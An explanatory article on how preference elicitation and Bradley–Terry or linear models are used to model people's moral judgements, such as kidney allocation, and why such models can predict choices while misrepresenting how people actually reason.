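# Why standard preference elicitation can produce models that miss how people actually judge

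## What is preference elicitation, and what kind of model does it produce?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, usually choices between options, to build a model of what they prefer or judge right. Designers of recommender systems use it to guess what a customer will like, and psychologists use it to study how people choose. AI researchers have also applied it to moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a scarce organ or whom a car with failed brakes should spare. There is no agreed formula for such decisions, but most people can say which of two outcomes seems better or less bad to them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that where ethicists cannot supply principles to program in, a machine can learn a model of people's opinions from such judgments and act on it.

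Preference elicitation produces a decision model, a formula or program fitted to a person's answers. The model predicts what the person would choose, including on questions they were never asked.

### The procedure

Kidney exchange illustrates the whole procedure. Patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor enter a pool, and an algorithm looks for the donor swaps that produce the most transplants. Often several sets of swaps tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues set out to break these ties using ordinary people's moral judgements.

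To decide which features would describe a patient, they first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Eighty answers put age among the things that ought to count, though the researchers concede that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its count. Another 53 named health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 named general health. Dependents came fourth with 18, but the researchers kept only the top three. A respondent who cares a great deal about a patient's children cannot show it in any later answer if the descriptions never mention children.

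Freedman and colleagues then used pairwise comparisons, in which people see two options and say which one should be chosen. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers. They were paid a dollar each and took seven minutes on average.

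The researcher then chooses a model class, the set of formulas the fitting procedure can search. Weighted sums of the features form one class, and decision trees form another. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes fitting as a search through the class for the member that predicts the recorded answers with the least error. Collecting more answers makes the search more precise but cannot produce a model outside the class.

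Finally, the model is used to make decisions in the person's place. In the kidney study, each of the eight patient profiles received a score. Among the solutions with the most transplants, the algorithm chose the one with the highest total score. Over five simulated years of daily matching, it matched patients with the best-liked profile (young, light drinker, otherwise healthy) nearly twice as often as those with the least-liked (old, heavy drinker, cancer in remission). Without the scores, patients of every profile had about a 62 per cent chance of being matched. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange.

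That last step turns a model of how often people choose each profile into a rule about whom to choose. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the study pooled everyone's answers into a single set of scores, so an algorithm using them will always pick the top profile over, for example, an otherwise identical heavy drinker. Yet the fitted scores imply that about one respondent in eleven would choose the heavy drinker.

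### Where researchers have used it

The largest application uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to judge dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. Their method fits a model to each voter, merges the models into one, and holds a vote among the options whenever a dilemma arises. They also proved that, under the standard models of noisy choice, the option with the highest score is always among the winners for any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The vote therefore reduces to a comparison of scores, so the moral decisions depend mostly on how the researchers obtained those scores. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same data, fitting 24 feature weights to the answers from each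 of 137 countries and treating each country as a voter.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Each participant built a model of their own views. The models then ranked the possible recipients, and a points system called the Borda rule combined the rankings. The participants in the data collection were three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers, according to *Social Choice and AI*, lecture slides by team member Procaccia (2026).

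Language model developers use the same methods on a very large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### The linear model and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of this work rests on two formulas, which usually appear together. A linear model scores each option by a weighted sum of its features:

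s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the option's feature values, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that the fitting procedure has to find. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a chance of being chosen. That chance is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The original version gives each option a positive score p without using any features. It sets P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), which is the same formula when p = e^s.

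Freedman and colleagues illustrate that version with three imaginary patients, a, b and c. Out of 100 people for each pair, 63 prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent. The fit is slightly off because the model has only two free numbers to match three observed percentages (multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the predictions). The model therefore assumes that how people split on two of the comparisons nearly determines how they split on the third.

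Noothigattu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as amounts of moral worth. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues share this concern and tested whether it affected their results. When they replaced their scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed. That is reassuring for tie-breaking, which depends almost entirely on the order of the scores, but it would not help anyone who wanted to weigh one patient against two.

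### A worked case: two patients and one kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The example throughout is one of their pairs, S2C1, which they designed to divide opinion. The feature values below are theirs, but the weights are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
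|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life to gain | 25 | 20 | 0.08 per year | +0.4 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | 0.5 each | +0.5 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 0.3 per year | −0.6 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Obesity level | normal | overweight | −0.2 per level | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.5 in favour of patient A, and the logistic function of 0.5 is 0.62. The model therefore predicts that a person with these weights would choose A with probability 0.62.

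Fitting the model works in reverse, because the answers are known and the weights are not. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The weights above give a probability of 0.62 to choosing A here and 0.38 to choosing B, so if the person chose B, the estimate shifts towards weights that count waiting time more heavily or dependents less. A single answer changes the estimate very little, but dozens or hundreds begin to narrow it down.

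In the actual study, 63.2 per cent of the responses favoured A. This is close to the model's 0.62 only by coincidence, since the weights were invented, and the two figures describe different things. The model's 0.62 describes one person, who would supposedly choose A in 62 of 100 repetitions of the question. The 63.2 per cent pools the responses of 52 people, and it could arise even if some of them always chose A and the rest always chose B.

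### What the formulas assume

Both formulas give each option a single score that does not depend on which option it is compared with. They therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, because a would need a higher score than b, b a higher score than c, and c a higher score than a. Boerstler and colleagues list the absence of such cycles among the assumptions of their own Bradley–Terry analysis.

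The weights are fixed as well. A year of waiting counts for 0.3 in every question, from first to last, however similar or different the patients are otherwise. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes stable preferences, often ordered by a linear formula, as the standard premise of the approach. It adds that some versions use only the differences between the two patients. Those versions treat a pair of patients with one and zero dependents the same as a pair with three and two.

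The model is also additive and linear, meaning that each feature contributes independently of the others and in a straight line. With the weights in the table, a second dependent adds exactly as much as a first, whether the patient stands to gain five years of life or 25. Linearity can also produce nonsensical results at the ends of a scale. The study's obesity scale has six levels and begins at underweight, so a penalty of 0.2 per level gives an underweight patient a small advantage over one of normal weight, which few respondents can have intended.

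Additivity can at least be checked. Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of their eight profiles, without assuming that the effects of the attributes add up. They found that cancer in remission cuts the score of a young light drinker by 76 per cent and that of a young heavy drinker by 65 per cent. Under strict additivity the two percentages would be equal, because adding a fixed amount to s multiplies p by a fixed factor. They are fairly close, so a weighted sum describes the group reasonably well. But the estimates pool 289 people, and an average can look additive even when the individual judgments are not.

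The remaining assumption is that inconsistent answers come from random error. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to suppose that, at each question, a person adds a random error to each score and picks the option with the larger total. Errors that follow a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution produce the logistic formula. Gaussian errors produce a similar model, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues used. Under either model, someone who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday has the same weights on both days, and only the errors differ. But the person may have changed their mind, or noticed the waiting times only on Thursday. The formula has no separate term for either event, so the fitting procedure will treat both as noise or adjust the weights to fit them.

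### Answers, preferences and process

When a model fits well, the researcher may have captured any of three things, and the formula looks the same in each case.

The least demanding thing for a model to match is a person's answers. Researchers test this by holding back some of the person's choices and having the model predict them. The share it predicts correctly is its predictive accuracy. High accuracy means that the model reproduces what this person says in response to similar questions under similar conditions.

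A single round of questions cannot establish that someone has a lasting preference. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day favours distributing medical resources equally and the next day favours maximising their benefit, although nothing relevant has changed. A survey taken on either day would record a clear answer, and a model could fit it perfectly, but nobody would know which policy the doctor really prefers, if either. If the model is to decide on the doctor's behalf next year, the doctor must have a real preference and still hold it then.

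The process is the steps a person takes to get from the two descriptions to a choice. Suppose one respondent weighs all the features as in the table, while another uses a heuristic, a rule that ignores part of the information, and looks only at years of life to gain. The second respondent picks A from the kidney pair, and the first probably does too. If patient A had waited one year instead of five, the weighted sum would favor B and the first respondent's chance of choosing A would fall to 0.33, but the second would still pick A. If the survey contained few pairs like this modified one, one formula could fit both people's choices well but misdescribe how one of them decides. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own work, the best-fitting model may not be the one the participant uses, and that two different models can make the same predictions.

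Cognitive faithfulness is the degree to which a model reaches its answer by the steps the person uses. Keswani and colleagues observe that earlier critics of moral preference elicitation mostly asked whether person and machine would reach the same judgement, and paid little attention to whether they would reach it in the same way. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Cousins and colleagues grant that an online recommender may only need to predict accurately. But kidney allocation has no independent right answer to check a model against, so they argue that people must be able to examine how the model decides before they can judge whether it is good.

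## How do people actually make these judgements?

To follow the linear formula, a person would have to look at every feature of both patients, weight each one and add up the results. Psychologists have described several simpler procedures, precisely enough to work out which patient each would lead someone to pick. When Keswani and colleagues asked 20 people to talk through their kidney decisions, many described simpler procedures like these.

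### The main decision rules

Tallying means counting the features that favour each option and choosing the option with the higher count. The size of an advantage makes no difference, so 20 extra years of life count for as much as one extra dependent.

Another rule is to choose whichever option does better on the most important feature. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, call this one-reason decision making. Their best-known version, Take The Best, neither looks up nor combines all the information. If the options tie on the most important feature, a person can use a lexicographic order, ranking the features and moving down the list only while the options are tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same.

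People may also treat a near-tie as a tie. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a rule for options with two features, in which a person chooses by the more important feature if the options differ on it by more than a set amount, and otherwise chooses by the other feature. His example is an employer who knows that intelligence scores are imprecise and so hires the more experienced candidate when the scores differ by three points or less.

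This can produce circular choices, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose someone chooses between patients by life-years gained, but goes by waiting time when the gap is five life-years or less. Patient X would gain 10 years and has waited seven, Y would gain 15 and has waited five, and Z would gain 20 and has waited three. X beats Y and Y beats Z on waiting time. But Z beats X, because a gap of ten life-years is too large to ignore, so no set of fixed scores can reproduce all three choices.

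Tversky showed that people make such choices, using bets that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose early choices suggested the rule, and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight made circular choices, and for five of them the pattern was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. At each step of the chain, one student chose the larger prize between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, yet chose the $4.00 bet over the $5.00 bet 85 per cent of the time. Because Tversky selected these students, their results don't show how common the pattern is. Among 36 new students, 13 met his test for it, and only six did when he made the gaps in probability larger.

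*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a general theory of choice in which each option is a set of aspects, such as "has dependents" or "has waited more than six years". The person picks an aspect, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. With two patients, an aspect that both have eliminates nobody, so only the differences matter. Suppose a respondent gives an importance of 3 to gaining more than 20 years of life, 2 to a wait of more than six years and 1 to a normal body weight. In the kidney pair from the last section, A has the long gain and the normal weight, while B has the long wait. The respondent therefore picks A with probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. This looks like the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each patient gets credit only for aspects the other lacks, so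 a patient's score depends on who they are compared with. The randomness also comes from which aspect the person happens to consider, not from an error added to a score.

The last rule is a threshold on a feature's value. Someone might count dependents only as "any" or "none", or consider waiting time only after five years.

Psychologists call a rule compensatory if a strength on one feature can offset a weakness on another. Weighted sums and tallying are compensatory. One-reason decisions, lexicographic order and elimination by aspects are not. For example, if life-years come first and the patients differ on them, the patient who would gain fewer cannot be chosen, however many dependents they have. Thresholds and the habit of ignoring small gaps can go with either kind of rule. Cousins and colleagues treat these simplifications as editing, which a person applies to each feature before comparing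 the patients. Editing still limits which strengths can offset which weaknesses, so if any number of dependents counts the same, a third child cannot make up for a shorter wait.

### The kidney pair under four rules

The rules disagree about the kidney pair, in which patient A would gain more years of life and patient B has waited longer.

| Rule | Working | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | A leads on life-years, dependents and weight; B leads on waiting time and work hours: 3 to 2 | A |
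| Life-years first | 25 against 20 | A |
| Longest wait first | 7 against 5 | B |
| Simplify, then compare what is left | Both have dependents; a five-year gap in life-years is too small to matter; obesity and work hours don't count; waiting time decides | B |

A researcher who records only "A" cannot tell whether the person tallied the lines or looked at just one. Knowing the type of rule does not settle the answer either, because the answer can depend on which gaps the person considers small. One person whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed treated dependents as "any or none", as in the bottom row, but thought the two-year gap in waiting time was the negligible one, went by life-years, and chose A.

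### Twenty people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public online between January and July 2024. Each person imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They heard background on dialysis, said which features should count, and then made three choices while thinking aloud. For the first choice, a script set two features that the person had just called relevant against each other, with everything else equal. The other two choices came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues and were the same for everyone.

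One of these shared comparisons was the kidney pair, with an added line showing that neither patient had committed serious crimes in the past. Fourteen of the 20 chose patient A. In the other comparison, patient A would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Twelve chose A. Boerstler and colleagues had found similar splits among their own respondents, with 63.2 per cent choosing A in the first comparison and 52.9 per cent in the second.

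Half of the interviewees used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and did not want to weigh one case against the other. Four thought waiting time mattered mainly once it reached five to ten years. They seem to have taken those numbers from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. These people might have used a different cut-off, or none, if the interviewers had left that fact out.

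Seven people set aside features on which the two patients were close, but they varied in how they used the remaining features. When a choice was hard, eight people relied on a single feature, though not all on the same one. In the second shared pair, one person was stuck and settled on patient B, who had more years to gain. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose patient A, who had waited longer.

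Four others gave the patients points. One of them used three methods in a single interview. For the kidney pair, this person counted three points for A and two for B, as in the table, but then added that dependents and life-years should weigh more. When the points came out equal in the other pair, the same person decided by the most important feature.

Easy choices revealed less than hard ones about how people judge. An interviewee who ranked life-years first chose A in the kidney pair almost at once, because life-years, dependents and body weight all favored A. This person said of the waiting list, "not even gonna look at that". The ranking became visible only in the harder pair, where life-years and dependents conflicted.

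For some people, whether a feature mattered depended on another feature. Two said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. Another generally put waiting time first but would make an exception for a new patient with only a year to live.

Fairness often limited which facts people were willing to use. Five interviewees were uneasy about counting features patients cannot control, such as obesity with a genetic cause, even if those features had some bearing on how well a transplant would go. Three suggested giving such contested features little or no weight, or using them only to break ties.

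Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the interview. Two of them revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for reasons. Another had dismissed work hours as irrelevant, but then focused on them in the kidney pair because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer.

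These counts are rough because only 20 people were interviewed. Even if they had been a random sample, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. The interviewees were online survey workers, mostly women, and fairly liberal on average. The interviews can show that some people report using these procedures, but they can't reliably show how many do.

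### Which linear assumptions fail

Some of what the interviewees described fits the linear model well. Keswani and colleagues note that a ranking of features resembles a set of unequal weights, and that adding up points is close to what the formula does. Most interviewees thought a description of weighing features matched their own approach, though they could not give exact weights. Steeply unequal weights can also reproduce a strict lexicographic order if the features take a limited range of values. For example, if the smallest difference in life-years gained outweighs all the other features combined, the patient who would gain more life-years always ranks first.

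Interviewees who consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, violate the assumption that each additional dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score. A researcher who knew about this threshold could recode dependents as 0 or 1 and keep the weighted sum. But people have different thresholds, and surveys that record only choices don't include questions about them. The problem is worse for models that use only the difference between the patients. Such models treat two dependents against one the same as one against none, but these interviewees consider the first a tie, while the second may decide their choice.

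Keswani and colleagues describe both kinds of cut-off as violations of additivity, but ignoring small gaps causes a more serious problem, which recoding a feature cannot fix. Whether a gap is small depends on both patients, so a person who ignores small gaps may have circular preferences, as with X, Y and Z. This rule therefore violates the assumption that each patient has a single score, whoever they are compared with.

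If having children matters only when the patient is young, the features do not contribute independently. Adding a term for the combination of age and children would help, but the researcher would have to think of it or search through every combination. The interviewees who changed their minds also violate the assumption that weights are stable.

Missing information can also change people's answers. The interviews mentioned only "dependents", whereas Boerstler and colleagues had specified elderly ones, and some interviewees pictured children. Someone who imagines a child today and an elderly parent next week could give different answers without any change in values. In the Bradley–Terry model, that difference would count as random error.

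A fairness limit may not show up in the fitted model. Suppose one respondent thinks obesity has no bearing on who should get a kidney, and another thinks it matters medically but would be unfair to use. The fitted weight for obesity will be near zero for both. If they learn that a patient's obesity was within the patient's control, the second respondent might start counting it, while the first would not. The two models would not predict that difference.

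Fitting a separate linear model to each person does not solve these problems. It allows the weights to vary between people, but still assumes that everyone judges by adding up weighted factors.

### Do people do what they say they do?

All of this relies on people's own accounts of their reasoning. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (2008), which compares ways of studying how people choose, lists the standard worries about verbal reports: people may have no access to their own thought processes, and they may forget or fabricate. Thinking aloud during the choice leaves less time to forget, but it may also push people towards reasons that sound respectable, especially if they are imagining themselves on a hospital committee. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the stated reasons matched people's unspoken considerations.

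One explanation in the study's interview transcripts looks doubtful. An interviewee said that waiting time mattered more in the second shared pair than in the kidney pair because the patients were closer together on dependents and life-years. However, the patients differed by one dependent in both pairs, and by ten life-years in the second pair compared with five in the kidney pair. The interviewee may have given waiting time more weight, but the reason they gave does not fit these patients.

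Tversky's experiment is more encouraging. After the sessions, one student explained that he took the higher prize when two bets were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Tversky thought this described the student's choices well. Such a rule can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The student did not think it would in his case, though he admitted he wasn't sure.

Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by recording which information people look at. An information board hides each fact until the person uncovers it, and a program called Mouselab does the same on a screen. Someone who weighs everything should uncover every fact about both options, while someone who decides by life-years should uncover only the life-years for each option.

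In 1976, John Payne used information boards to track how people chose between apartments. With two apartments, their searches were consistent with weighing strengths against weaknesses. When there were six or twelve, they eliminated most of them using very little information. This result somewhat favours the linear model, since preference surveys nearly always show two options at a time.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson later studied when shortcuts make sense. For *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), they simulated various strategies and compared their accuracy. No single heuristic did well in every situation, but under time limits several were clearly more accurate than a normative procedure, presumably because there was too little time to finish a full calculation. They then traced what people looked at in two studies. People's behaviour corresponded to a significant degree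 with the strategies that were efficient in the simulation, and it changed with the options on offer and with time pressure. The interviewee who tallied in one pair and used a single feature in the next therefore looks quite ordinary. It also means that a model of someone's leisurely answers may not describe how they decide in a hurry.

Eye-tracking gives similar results without hiding any information. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (2022) showed people 30 scenarios in a fixed layout. The number of attributes they never looked at in a scenario, averaged across people, tended to grow as the task went on. People also looked at attributes in the top half of the screen sooner than those in the bottom half. Boerstler and colleagues put 60 kidney scenarios in each session, so their respondents also had plenty of opportunity to start skipping information.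 But they shuffled the order of the features between scenarios, so no one feature always had the advantage of being at the top.

Attention may also change how much a feature counts. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Attention biases the process of risky decision‐making*, review eye-tracking research on risky choices and conclude that a feature gains weight in the decision when it attracts more attention. If the same is true of patients, a fitted weight partly reflects how noticeable the feature was on the page.

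Hypothetical questions may exaggerate how much information people ignore. According to *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a 2022 review, people use up to 20 per cent more of the attribute information when an experiment gives them a real incentive to choose what they prefer. Answers to a kidney survey don't affect who gets a kidney. A doctor choosing between two real patients might read all the information about them, even if survey respondents don't.

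The studies in this research that come closest to moral judgement are about dividing money and other goods between people. *The impact of inequality on social value orientation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people divided goods among three recipients. People who aimed for the largest total, people who tried to help the worst-off, and people who acted out of envy each moved their eyes between the numbers in a different pattern. This supports the idea that people with different moral aims also process the options differently. But none of these studies recorded what people look at when they choose between patients.

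Gaze is an imperfect measure of what people take in. According to the 2022 review, people can look straight at an attribute without taking it in. An attribute can also influence a choice without being looked at directly. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (2025), monkeys chose between options with two attributes each, often without looking directly at every one of the four attribute bars on the screen. Both attributes still influenced their choices, which suggests that they saw the rest in their peripheral vision. Even a perfect record of what someone took in would not show how they combined it. A respondent who reads all five lines about patients A and B may be weighing them, tallying them, or checking the other four before deciding by life-years anyway.

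## Can a model predict people's choices and still have their reasoning wrong?

A model can predict people's choices and still have their reasoning wrong, because different procedures often lead to the same choices. When psychologists were starting to fit weighted sums to clinicians' judgements, Hoffman (1960) argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that even a formula that predicted all their judgements would not reveal the mental process behind those judgements. His simplest example is a judge whose ratings equal X + Y. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) gives the same ratings as long as X + Y isn't negative, so no number of ratings could show whether the judge adds two numbers or does something more roundabout.

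Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term he took from mineralogy. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Both minerals have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces a person's judgements, but its internal steps may or may not resemble the person's.

### The psychologist who looked for patterns

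Hoffman's own data show how hard it is to infer a judge's reasoning from how well a formula fits the judge's ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the judge rated the same profiles again some days later, the reliability of the ratings was only 0.876, so the formula left practically nothing to explain. Hoffman also asked his judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information to show how much each had mattered. This judge's points differed noticeably from the fitted weights. A second judge's points agreed closely with the weights, although the formula fitted that judge's ratings less well, at 0.829. Either the first judge's points or the fitted weights may misrepresent how that judge reasoned, and the high correlation does not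 help decide which.

In another case, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described looking for an overall pattern, paying most attention to extreme scores and considering four of the scores in pairs. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and used a curve to play down middling values. The formula's results correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, slightly below the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

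Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be true, but by his own warning, the weighted sum's small advantage doesn't show that the psychologist was adding up scores. Hoffman's formula was also only one way of turning the description into mathematics, and another might have predicted more accurately than the weighted sum.

### Why weighted sums fit so many judgements

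In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) attributes the success of weighted sums to how closely they approximate any rule in which more of a feature always pushes the answer the same way, whatever the values of the other features. He and Leonard Rorer confirmed this in computer simulations of several non-linear rules. Measurement error makes the approximation even closer. For example, if a rule accepts only people who score above a cut-off on both of two tests, the border between acceptance and rejection is a sharp corner. If the test scores are noisy, the best achievable border becomes a curve, and with enough noise it is nearly a straight line, which is what a weighted sum produces.

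A model can predict values closely while misrepresenting how they were produced, as Yntema and Torgerson (1961) showed using values they generated themselves. They assigned a value to each of a set of ellipses by the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so the effect of size always depends on the other two features. Yet adding the three features with equal weights gave numbers that correlated 0.97 with the assigned values. Anyone who judged the sum by its correlation would wrongly conclude that the features contribute independently.

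A model can also predict well with the wrong weights. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) compared weights fitted to human judges' predictions with random weights on five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each feature's effect in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They put the features on a common scale and generated 10,000 random models for each task. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the average correlations between each kind of model's predictions and the actual outcomes.

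| Outcome | Weights fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, with Oregon judges | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of the ellipses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges' weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights beat them in all five. These comparisons use correlations with outcomes such as grades, so they don't measure how well each model matched the judges' answers. The models of the judges also predicted the outcomes better than the judges themselves did. Dawes had believed that such models work because they extract an expert's sound principles from inconsistent behaviour. After seeing the random models, he thought they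 might work because almost any weights will do if they have the right signs. A model can evidently be useful even if its particular weights have little to do with the person it came from.

A model can predict choices well with the wrong weights because different weighted sums of the same features tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their relative weights are reversed. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Near the best weights, accuracy therefore changes very little as the weights change, which Dawes, following von Winterfeldt and Edwards, calls a flat maximum.

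Dawes adds the condition that the features should not be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5 between X and Y, the two sums correlate at only 0.50. This matters for kidney surveys because researchers often write comparisons in which one patient is ahead on some features and behind on others. Choices in these comparisons reveal far more about a person's weights than choices between pairs in which one patient is better on nearly everything. If a survey consists mostly of these easier pairs, a model could predict the respondent's choices accurately with weights that badly misrepresent the respondent.

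The wrong kind of formula can even have the higher correlation. Birnbaum (1973) constructed hypothetical data in which a multiplicative model correlated better with the results than a linear one, although the linear model was more appropriate. He also plotted multiplicative data with a separate line for each level of the second feature. The lines intersected, whereas lines for additive data would have been parallel. Researchers can use such a plot to see differences in structure that they would miss from a single correlation. But they need to ask about the right combinations of features, and a random selection of pairs may contain few of them.

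### A strict ranking that looks like a weighted sum

A weighted sum with steeply unequal weights can match a lexicographic rule exactly, as long as the features take a limited range of values.

Suppose that four features describe each patient, each with a value of 0, 1 or 2, and that higher is better. One respondent ranks the features and decides by the first on which the patients differ. The model scores each patient as

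s(x) = 27x₁ + 9x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄

A one-point lead on the first feature adds 27 to a patient's score. The largest possible deficit on the other three features is two points on each, which subtracts 18 + 6 + 2 = 26, so the patient who leads on the first feature always scores higher. The same holds further down the list. A one-point lead on the second feature adds 9, and deficits on the last two can subtract at most 8. The rule and the formula agree on all 6,561 ordered pairs of the 81 possible patients.

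The model would predict every choice correctly, even in a survey that asked every possible question. But anyone who read the weights as a description of the respondent's thinking would conclude that the respondent trades the features off at a fixed rate, with three points on the second making up for one on the first. The respondent would never accept such a trade, and the survey's values don't go high enough to test it.

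Suppose the values now run from 0 to 4, and one patient leads by one point on the first feature while another leads by four on the second, with everything else equal. The respondent still chooses the first patient, but the formula gives that patient 27 points and the second 36, so it predicts the opposite choice. Weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 would fix this, because a one-point lead on the first feature would add 125 points and the other features together could offset at most 124. But no answer from the original survey could have shown that the larger weights were needed.

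An ordinary accuracy test would also barely reveal the problem. The wider range allows 390,625 ordered pairs, and the old weights still give the right answer for 376,025 of them, or 96.3 per cent. They give the opposite answer for 3.1 per cent and predict a tie for the remaining 0.6 per cent. The errors all occur where one option is slightly better on a more important feature but much worse on less important ones. If the model were allocating kidneys, its mistakes would fall entirely on the patients in those pairs.

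### Choices that no score can fit

A person who tallies can pose the opposite problem, in which no set of weights reproduces the choices. Take three patients, described by three features:

P = (2, 1, 0)  Q = (1, 0, 2)  R = (0, 2, 1)

P is ahead of Q on the first two features, Q is ahead of R on the first and third, and R is ahead of P on the second and third. Each wins by two features to one, so the tallier picks P over Q, Q over R and R over P. Fixed scores cannot reproduce this cycle, even with curves or interactions added, because each patient would still have only one number.

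The circular choices depend on the features having three levels. If each feature were either present or absent, counting the leads would give the same result as subtracting one patient's total from the other's, and tallying would be a weighted sum with equal weights. Simplifying every feature to two levels therefore removes the evidence of circular choices.

With three levels per feature, the evidence is present but easy to miss. Three features allow 27 patients and 729 ordered pairs, and the tallier prefers one patient to the other in 540 of those pairs. Adding up the features with equal weights predicts 516 of the 540 choices correctly, or 95.6 per cent, and gives a tie in the other 24, which include the pairs among P, Q and R. So a model can predict more than 95 per cent of a person's choices even when it cannot in principle represent their preferences.

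### How common are circular preferences?

Whether such cases matter in practice depends partly on how often people really choose in circles. Tversky's experiment with bets, described in the previous section, is still the best-known evidence that they do. Cousins and colleagues cite it among decades of work showing that people systematically violate classical assumptions about choice, including strong forms of transitivity. Evidence for outright circles is more disputed. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed Tversky's results with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of his eight students. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tried versions of the bets on much larger groups, without selecting people who showed the pattern, and concluded that few had truly circular preferences.

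Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a deeper objection, that a person's total choices can form a circle even if none of their individual rankings does. Suppose a person ranks three options as P > Q > R, Q > R > P or R > P > Q, each a third of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but over many repetitions the person will choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P two-thirds of the time each.

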